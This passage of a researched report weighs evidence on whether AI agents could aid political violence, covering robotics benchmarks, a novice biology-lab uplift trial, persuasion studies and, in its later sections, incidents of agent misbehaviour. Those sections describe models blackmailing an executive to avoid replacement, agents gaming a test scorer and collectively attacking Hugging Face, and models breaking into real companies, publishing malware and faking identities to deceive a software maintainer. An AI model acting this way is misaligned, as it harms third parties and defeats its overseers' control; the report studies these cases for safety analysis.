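| Always 180 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 half the time, 180 the other half | 0 | 900 | 1 |
| 150 half the time, 210 the other half | 900 | 900 | 0.5 |

The first two agents miss by the same distance on average, but the first behaves as if it had the wrong target, while the second's attempts scatter around the right one.

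Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models spent reasoning and taking actions, the more incoherent their failures became, across all the tasks and leading models they measured. Making models larger had different effects in different experiments, so the researchers doubt that size alone will remove the problem.

This counts against the idea of an AI system that quietly pursues its own violent project for months, because such a system would have to go wrong in the same direction again and again. It is only moderate evidence, though. Incoherence is a share of the error, so it can rise while the error itself shrinks. If the first agent in the table stopped ordering 30 too many lunches and was instead out by three in either direction, its incoherence would rise from 0 to 1 even though its orders would be much more accurate. The study also provides little information about runs that succeed,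 and it predates the jump in ability between July and September.

When an agent follows someone's instructions, incoherent errors are in one way easier to manage than consistent ones. Someone who can run the task several times and compare the results will catch many incoherent errors, while a consistent error looks the same every time. Comparing runs helps with drafting a document, but not with a step that the agent can take only once.

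### Whether notes can replace practice

There is now strong evidence that better notes can improve an AI system's performance. Astra's score rose from less than two-thirds of the maximum to almost all of it with no change to its weights, only a better record of what it had seen and thought. In another of ARC Prize's tests, where the model could run code, it wrote programs for each game that predicted what would happen next, then compared the predictions with the results. Such a program is closer to a skill than to a note, because it works the same way every time and an agent with no memory of writing it can still use it. Agents can also copy these files to one another instantly, whereas the militants in Kenney's research learned mostly by spending time with people who already had the skills.

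The objection is that some skill, Kenney's mētis, can't be written down. An experienced organiser who can't say what she heard in the caterer's voice can't put it in her notes. An agent might also have thousands of pages of notes after ten conferences, and finding the page that matters would take the judgement that experience was supposed to provide. Astra misjudged what to write down even in games that take a person a few minutes.

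Each side is right about some tasks, depending largely on the feedback an agent gets. If an agent can test an idea immediately and the answer stays true, it can turn experience into rules or code, and its fixed weights hardly matter. This is the case in games with constant rules and in much of computing. When feedback is slow, ambiguous or different each time, people improve through practice in ways that nobody has shown an agent can reproduce by keeping notes. Even quick feedback isn't always enough. The agents in METR's experiment on speeding up the training of a small model could measure every attempt and still gained little.

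A model may also need less practice than a person because its training has already given it a very wide range of skills. Researchers have yet to run a fairly simple experiment in which an agent with its notes and a person new to the work each do the same kind of messy job fifty times. They would then compare how much each improved between the first attempt and the last.

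## Tests of physical action and of influence over people

Notes probably replace practice least well in physical work, where much of the skill is manual. They may also be inadequate for dealing with people, who rarely react the same way twice. An AI system has no body, so it would have to control a machine, guide a willing person through the work, or get other people to act for it. The evidence on all three comes from harmless tasks.

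### Robots controlled by language models

Many robots that use a language model divide the work between two models. The language model uses the request and camera images to choose the next step, such as picking up a cup. A second model, trained on examples of robot movement, turns that step into commands for the motors. A robot can therefore fail by choosing the wrong step or by carrying out the right one clumsily.

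*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only how well language models choose what a robot should do next. It comes from Andon Labs, which also built the vending machine simulation. The models controlled a small wheeled robot with no arms, using simple commands to drive forward, turn, take a photo, go to a point on a map or send a message. The job was to deliver butter to someone in the building. Six models each had five attempts at every task, which included five parts of the job tested separately and then a complete delivery. Three people also steered the robot from a web page with the same commands, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance.

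| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Best of the six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms taking the butter | 20% | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 60% | 100% |
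| Make the complete delivery | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 95% |

Two successes in five attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, so the ranking of the models means little. There is much stronger evidence that the models did worse than people. All six models failed every attempt to notice that the recipient had moved, 30 in total, while every person managed it through the same camera. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the models kept choosing points in a straight line, ignoring walls, until the robot happened to drift round the corner.

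Training a model for robotics didn't help either. Gemini ER 1.5, a Google model trained to reason about physical surroundings, averaged 27%, a lower score than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

These models are over a year old, and their successors are far better at working out unfamiliar games, so current models would probably at least plan routes better. It is harder to guess how much better they would be at noticing that a person isn't where the map shows them, because that is less like playing a game with fixed rules.

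### Familiar and unfamiliar places

Robotics companies often demonstrate their machines folding clothes or unloading a dishwasher. These demonstrations don't show how many attempts came before or whether the robot could do the same task in another home. Many of the strongest results of 2026 come from simulators, which at least let researchers vary the surroundings and repeat the test hundreds of times.

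*RoboCasa365* (2026) describes a wide range of simulated kitchen tasks. Some need a single skill, such as turning off a stove. Others combine several skills, and the hardest group uses combinations that were absent from the robot model's initial training. *EmbodiedRSI* (2026) reports 71.3% success on these unseen combinations, compared with 40.1% for the best earlier method. The robot model's weights stayed fixed, so the gain came from the scaffold around it, as it did in GPT-6 Astra's games. The same system succeeded 86.8% of the time in a second simulator after the researchers changed the instructions or swapped the positions of objects.

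Progress has been rapid, but a 71.3% success rate is still far from dependable. At that rate, a robot would complete five independent tasks in a row only about 18% of the time. The errors *RoboCasa365* lists are also basic. In the tasks where its best model performed worst, the robot dropped a bowl just before reaching the microwave, turned on the wrong burner, or put the mug in the wrong place under the coffee machine.

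Average scores hide large differences between tasks. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports the robot's success rates on unseen layouts before and after an improvement process.

| Simulated task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86.4% |
| Fasten screws | 9.1% | 81.8% |
| Fold clothes | 40.9% | 59.1% |
| Plug in a charger | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| Make toast | 28.9% | 28.9% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

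An adult would find all of these tasks easy, and it isn't obvious from them why a robot would learn to fasten screws but not to make toast. It is therefore hard to predict from one success what else a robot can do.

Speed is another limitation. In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), language models steered a simulated robot arm after learning from demonstrations. They succeeded in 75% to 100% of attempts in eight tasks that used only objects absent from the demonstrations. But an attempt took a median of 6.4 minutes with GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, and the arm spent about 80% of that time waiting for the model. Such delays matter much more around people, who move, than when stacking bowls.

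Anthropic has also published a robotics score for its newest public model, Fable 5.2. The model scored 64.9% on a benchmark called RoboDojo, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. This figure is hard to interpret without a human score or the test conditions.

The best evidence on unfamiliar places comes from *HomeLoop* (2026), which simulates a household robot that can also operate connected devices. The researchers tested Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model, in one main house and then in ten others. They included only combinations of home and task that a hand-written program could complete. Gemma completed 73 of the 174 combinations (42.0%). If it had done as well as in the main house, it would have completed 105 (60.3%). It also did things the rules prohibited, which it had never done in the main house. In seven of eight homes, it switched off the stove while a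 resident was cooking.

Gemma is much smaller than the leading models, and this was a simulation with one run of each combination. A stronger model's performance might drop less in unfamiliar surroundings. Still, Gemma succeeded nearly two fifths less often there, which gives a rough idea of how much a demonstration in a familiar room can mislead.

Physical trials tend to be narrower than simulated ones. *SC3-Eval* (2026) tested versions of a robot model on a real machine that cleared a table. Its unfamiliar task used the same table and objects and changed only where each object went. No run lasted more than 20 seconds. These limits were reasonable for checking whether a simulated video could predict what the real robot would do, but the trials were very different from sending a robot into a building it has never seen.

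An AI agent that depends on a general-purpose robot is therefore much weaker at physical action than at computer work. These robots still get wrong everyday movements that the people in START's and Schuurman's cases could mostly take for granted. Machines built for a single purpose, such as autonomous weapons, are an exception because their designers have already solved most of the physical problem. For most plots, though, an AI system would need a person to do the physical work.

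### A laboratory trial with novices

A randomised trial is a good way to measure uplift, meaning how much advice from an AI system improves what a person can physically do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, 77 were randomly given access to leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 had the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The tasks stood in for dual-use skills, which are valuable in medicine but could also help someone make a weapon. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals by those filters can't explain the results.

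The main outcome was whether people completed a sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks, and only weak evidence that it didn't help.

The tasks turned out to be so hard that the trial was too small to support firmer conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given how few people succeeded without AI, they later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Odds are successes divided by failures, so doubling odds of 5 to 71 gives 10 to 71, which raises the success rate from 6.6% to 12.3%. If AI had nearly doubled the share of novices who finished, the trial would probably have missed it.

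Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all five tasks in the study, including two outside the main sequence. This gave them more successes to analyze, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and values below 1, which would mean AI access made success less likely. Under their model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

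People with AI also got further through the tasks. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This might matter outside the trial, because someone who gets nearly to the end may succeed with more time. It might also mean that AI mainly helps novices get started, and helps less with the work that requires skilled hands. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits Kenney's finding that people learn practical skills better by seeing and doing than by reading. As the weeks passed, those with AI thought it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

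The trial could overstate or understate what people could do with AI in a real plot. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they broke the work into separate tasks, so finishing the sequence did not mean that someone could run a whole project. However, participants had just four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never gave it a photograph of their work, so a more skilled user might have gained more. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

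Since the trial began, developers have also replaced its initial models, such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, several times. No one has published a comparable trial with a model from 2026, so the best experimental evidence on this kind of uplift comes from much weaker systems than those available now.

### Developers' own judgements about weapons

AI companies assess their newer models for the same danger, and Anthropic has published the most relevant conclusions. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also treated Claude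 Sonnet 5.5, a less powerful model, as having reached CB-1 when deciding which protections to apply.

Anthropic's assessment sounds more alarming than the trial's result, but the two are compatible. Anthropic was judging models over a year newer than those in the trial, and people with basic technical training may get more from good advice than complete novices do. Anthropic could also conclude that a model "could meaningfully help" without showing that many users would finish anything. The trial did not rule out a 2.5-fold effect on each task, which most people would call meaningful help.

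The two assessments also have different purposes. Hong and colleagues wanted to estimate an average effect accurately. A developer has to decide whether to add safeguards before it knows whether a model is dangerous, and it may sensibly assume the model is dangerous if it can't rule this out. According to *Behold Mythos!* (2026), Anthropic had found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5, the previous version, to develop such weapons. That suggests the CB-1 threshold is far from sharp.

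The higher threshold, CB-2, has also changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover models that could "significantly help" people who might develop new weapons, but now requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new wording among its policy changes, and ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that the company regards it as a clarification. The difference looks substantial, however, since The Next Web adds that Anthropic's models may give relevant people significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. A model below CB-2 could therefore be quite dangerous in the hands of a capable group.

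*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from exercises in which expert teams wrote reports with help from Anthropic's newest model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. In each of two exercises, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. Yet no report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model exaggerated how original its ideas were and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

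This resembles the poor judgement METR found when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Judgement may also be the easiest part of the assessment to get wrong. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, found that the conclusion about CB-2 rested mostly on models failing to show strategic judgement or produce expert-level ideas in exercises run by people. Such exercises are expensive and hard for outsiders to check. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic hasn't explained what score would have changed its mind.

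A developer also has a commercial interest in a low danger rating, since a higher one can delay or restrict a product. Anthropic's admission that its models reach CB-1 goes against that interest, so it is somewhat more credible than the finding that they don't reach CB-2, though neither can replace a new trial.

### Winning arguments and donations

An AI system that directs people needs influence over them, which may be easier for language models than handling objects because they can exert it in words. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. The median conversation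 lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

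The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of them practise with the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead but did not remove it.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' pace and message length. Normally it wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The AI's advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from how much information it could provide, rather than from a special understanding of the person it was writing to.

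In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. This is the most important result for judging an AI director, because people gave up real money.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they donated.

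### From persuasion to recruitment

A system's success against champion debaters does not show that it could recruit terrorists. Someone who changes their rating of a policy gives up nothing, and someone who donates to a children's charity gives up less than a pound for a cause that few people oppose. Someone who joins a violent plot could lose their freedom or their life, and would have to do something that most people find abhorrent. There is no reason to expect the same arguments to persuade people to join, and offering more facts may not help much.

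Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that an AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. Persuading people to agree with a cause would be only the first part of recruitment. A recruit also has to stay committed through weeks or months of preparation, whereas most of the measured effect on opinions had disappeared within a year. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, so the AI never had to get their attention or earn enough trust for them to tell it anything dangerous. Human recruiters can also use friendship and shared experience, which the experiments did not include.

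For these reasons, the experiments are weak evidence that AI can recruit people, but they don't show that it can't. They measured average effects, whereas recruitment depends on very unusual people. If a conversation could push one person in 100,000 towards violence, a study with 6,923 participants would have about a 7% chance of including such a person. A chatbot with millions of users could reach many of them. It could also talk to the same person every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. In a lawsuit, Jonathan Gavalas's family alleges that a chatbot had a far more serious influence on him than any experiment has measured.

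Nobody could ethically run an experiment to test directly whether a chatbot can recruit people to terrorism, so the evidence will have to come from real cases. In those cases, it is much harder to tell what the chatbot caused from what the person already intended.

### Agents that hire people

An AI agent can get physical work done by paying people, without converting them to a cause. The website RentAHuman advertises itself as a place where AI agents can hire people. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected public task advertisements on one day in May. Removing promotions and other irrelevant posts left 779 tasks, all but one of them from RentAHuman. Of these, 48.5% involved some action in the physical world.

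AI agents posted far fewer of the tasks than the publicity might suggest. The site labelled the employer as human for 676 tasks and as an agent or bot for 72. Those 72 tasks came from just 20 displayed names, and nobody had checked the labels. Even when the label named an agent, a person may have written and supervised the task. More than half of all the tasks had already been cancelled. YeckehZaare studied advertisements, not completed work, so his figures can't show how often anyone did what an agent asked.

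An employer who can't be present has to ask for proof that the work was done. Of the tasks, 37.1% required a photograph, 26.6% a video and 30.9% evidence of the worker's identity. Among tasks labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75.0% required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55.3% of those labelled human. YeckehZaare chose this comparison after seeing the data and treats it only as a hypothesis.

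AI agents have been bad at checking on people in other tests. The models in *Butter-Bench* mostly left without waiting for confirmation that the recipient had taken the butter, one of them within six seconds of announcing its arrival. Agents running the simulated vending machine were similarly careless about deliveries. Hiring a person adds another source of error to an agent's plan, since the worker may misunderstand the job, do half of it or lie about having done it.

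*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, concludes that people use software to post tasks on such sites and that some of the tasks are abusive. It adds that researchers need to repeat the measurements on other sites and over longer periods before saying how common either is. Ordinary errands are also an easy test of an agent's authority over people, because someone paid to collect a parcel has little reason to ask questions. A worker who becomes suspicious can refuse, tell others or call the police, and an agent would have to notice the suspicion from whatever the worker chose to send it.

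## What AI agents have done in simulations and on live systems

Most tests of AI agents measure how often an agent finishes its task, and reveal little about what it will do when it can't finish by permitted means or when finishing would hurt someone. Researchers have studied how agents act in these situations using simulations with fictional victims. Since 2025, AI agents have also done most or all of the work in several attacks on real organisations, which provide evidence of what agents can do as well as what they are disposed to do.

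### Simulated companies

In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 leading models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. According to *Agentic Misalignment*, beSpacific's repost of the study's highlights, the companies assigned the models only harmless business goals. The researchers then had the company either plan to replace the model with a newer version or adopt a new direction that conflicted with the model's assigned goal. In at least some runs, models from every developer acted against the company when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve the goal.

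In the best-known scenario, the model reads emails showing that the executive who plans to replace it is having an affair. According to Anthropic's original paper, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs. In a more extreme scenario, an executive is trapped in a room where he will die unless an automatic alert brings help. Most of the models cancelled the alert in at least some runs.

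These scenarios were very artificial. The researchers had closed off the harmless ways of reaching the goal and put the compromising emails where the model was bound to read them. In the scenario with the trapped executive, which Anthropic considered less realistic than the others, the danger was part of the setup and the model only had to make one choice. This is evidence about the model's disposition, but the task required hardly any of the six abilities.

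Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the blackmail scenario was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. If these statements reflected what was driving its behaviour, this is the opposite of what we would expect from a model that was play-acting because it had recognised a test.

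*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which Anthropic says it knew of no such behaviour outside tests at the time. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. This seems a fair description of how the models chose blackmail, but they chose it to serve a business goal that somebody had given them.

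Newer models do better in these scenarios. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, almost never behaved this way but often recognised that it was being tested. The scenarios are also now well known, so a model's good behaviour in them is weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

### Simulated attacks that nobody requested

More worryingly, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people rely on and gains access to their systems when they install it. Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task in this way in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had switched off OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse, so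 these rates don't describe the product customers use.

OpenAI's own tests, however, found less misbehaviour overall in Astra than in Sol. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an OpenAI test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its permitted scope. The rate was 48.2% for Sol without its usual safeguards and 0.0% for Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports another simulation, in which Astra received 34 serious flags for misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks and Sol received 73, although Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

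The results may differ because a model can improve on one kind of test without becoming more restrained in general. OpenAI built the test with the 0.0% result after its agents had attacked a real company, so the test resembles a situation the developers already had in mind. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

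Skill may also explain part of AISI's result. Its figures appear to count completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of them even if it is no more inclined to try. The rise from 6.3% to 29.2% could therefore reflect both greater inclination and greater ability, and separating the two would require knowing how many attacks the model attempted.

### Attacks on live systems

Four cases from 2025 and 2026 involved real organisations that had not agreed to take part. People set the original task in all four, but the espionage campaign was the only case in which anyone wanted the victims attacked.

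| Case | Who supplied the goal | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | Human spies | Unknown; Anthropic investigated for ten days | Anthropic closed the accounts |
| Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | OpenAI, through a test | Shared work from 8 July, with the attack from 10 to 13 July | Most agents stopped at once, and Hugging Face locked out the others |
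| Break-ins during Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Anthropic and a partner, through tests | About 10 to 34 hours of work per run | It varied; one model stopped by itself |
| Unsanctioned acts in AISI's test, July 2026 | AISI, through a test | 25 to 28 July | A security alert, after which staff ended every run within an hour |

### An espionage campaign under human orders

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes how hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the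 tactical work.

This is the clearest case so far of an agent following orders from people who meant harm. Claude showed planning by carrying out many connected steps with little supervision. It also showed some persistence, though its operators were there to redirect it. Its main weakness was that its results were unreliable. It sometimes claimed to have login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its results, which Anthropic described as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

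The 80 to 90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much the work depended on Claude. People did a small share, but they chose the victims and decided when to go further, which gave them good opportunities to catch an invented result. Without them, an agent would have based its next steps on that result. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for outsiders to check its account.

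### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, while taking a test of hacking skill. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside account. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which did not pay them but could redact confidential information.

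The test asked each agent to break into a program by using one particular flaw. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

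Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 in helping their fellow agents. The categories overlap, and the investigators had little time to check the AI model's sorting. Still, hostility to Hugging Face doesn't appear among the motives, and the agents seem to have been interested in the company as a possible source of clues.

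The attack is strong evidence of persistence, because the project outlasted individual agents. An agent that is about to stop can pass on its findings in a few messages. The agent that started the board had a limited budget. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first agent sent it a file of findings. The second agent then issued hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

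The agents also showed planning and some learning from failure. They divided the work, reserved shared equipment, and put proposals to the board so others could veto them. When one agent's experiment permanently ended its own run, others warned against repeating it. Another agent predicted from very little data that the computers would soon reset, and others pointed out that the prediction had failed. But coordination often broke down. One agent gave the rest about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, then took their silence as consent.

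But the project was based on the agents' false belief that OpenAI's scorer would read the record of their actions and reject answers obtained by cheating. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had found a way to produce answers that would have earned full marks, yet hundreds of them then spent days working on this nonexistent problem.

This is a serious failure of reliability, and having more agents didn't prevent it. People can often correct a colleague's mistake because they have different experience, but agents with the same weights are probably prone to the same wrong assumptions. In the terms of the study by Hägele and colleagues, the agents could correct some of the variance in one another's errors but not a bias they all shared.

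Many agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to join. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a dataset, and a third vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% joined in. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them did.

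It is unclear how much of this cooperation arose by itself. A researcher at OpenAI told the investigators that the agents had trained to work with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Agents with that habit could be easy to recruit into a harmful project, but they would be cooperating out of habit rather than loyalty to a cause.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably shut them down. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

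The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse most of this material. Sol made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they warn that it may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In each incident, Claude's task was to find secret information in a fictional network. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a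 misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner.

In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and took data from the company. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which ran on 15 real systems before the host site's security measures removed it about an hour later. The model used information from one of these systems to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the company was real.

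Mythos 5 provides the best evidence of persistence and planning. It needed an account to publish the software, and getting the account required other things it didn't have. It tried and failed to find money to pay for one of them, then backtracked and found a free alternative. The agent thus created an opportunity that nobody had given it. The break-ins needed only basic techniques, but the two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed them.

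Anthropic at first blamed the tests more than the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) judged the models much more harshly. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown each piece of evidence in isolation were also much more likely than the original to recognise a real system.

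Anthropic calls this behaviour reckless and the reasoning biased, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whichever way let it continue. The internal model that had stopped by itself continued the attack in most of the repeated runs, so its stopping is less reassuring than it first seemed. These experiments also weaken the inference from Claude Opus 4's blackmail rates, because they suggest that what a model writes about whether a situation is real can be a poor guide to why it acts as it does.

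The later assessment adds a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it had been unable to abort its task. An agent may therefore look more determined than it is because its scaffold gives it no way to stop. This affects what we can infer about the model from the incident, though it makes little difference to the victim.

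Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide evidence. It also tested newer models in a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. METR has agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff.

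### An attempt to deceive real people

On 28 July, a security alert at AISI led its staff to a test in which agents had been taking action against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the test with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About 21% of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and 3% of the 35 Sol runs included at least one such action.

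Those percentages are less informative than they look, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public was suspicious of another of the agent's files and opened it only in an isolated environment.

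AISI's incident is the most direct evidence from any of these cases about how AI agents deal with people. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had shown that AI can change the opinions of volunteers who had no reason to be suspicious. AISI's incident shows that an agent will sometimes try to deceive people on its own initiative and can keep trying over several exchanges. It is much weaker evidence that such deception works, because the agent's most serious attempts failed against people who were paying attention. AISI adds that several attempts came close to succeeding and that stopping them depended on human vigilance.

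Difficulty explains part of the behaviour, because a mistake in some of the instructions led agents to believe that they could not solve the task within its limits. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had everything they needed. OpenAI points out that the instructions identified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits, but did not cover how agents could use the open internet. The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given that AISI had allowed internet access and disabled the filters. That is a fair criticism of the test, but the runs still show that these two conditions were enough for agents to behave this way, without anyone suggesting that they deceive people.

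AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. On 23 October, it published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved this way.

### Whether the same behaviour could serve a violent goal

These incidents can seem directly relevant to terrorism, because persistence and coordination don't depend on the goal. An agent that hands over its notes before it stops, or finds another route when someone blocks the first, could do the same for a political aim. The agents in the three tests worked for hours or days towards a test score. A person could replace that goal in one sentence, and the operators behind GTG-1002 did supply a harmful one.

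The Hugging Face attack also shows that recognising a wrong is not enough to stop an agent. One agent reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. People in violent groups make similar excuses. The agents also had plenty of help, because each newcomer to the board found hundreds of others already working on the same project.

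There are good reasons to doubt that any of this extends to political violence. In all three tests, people had told the agents to hack something, so attacking the wrong computer was a much smaller departure from their instructions than hurting a person. The agents worked in software, where feedback is quick, and took no physical action. The agents at Hugging Face also had a shared objective and an enormous amount of computing power that OpenAI was paying for, neither of which a terrorist group could easily replicate.

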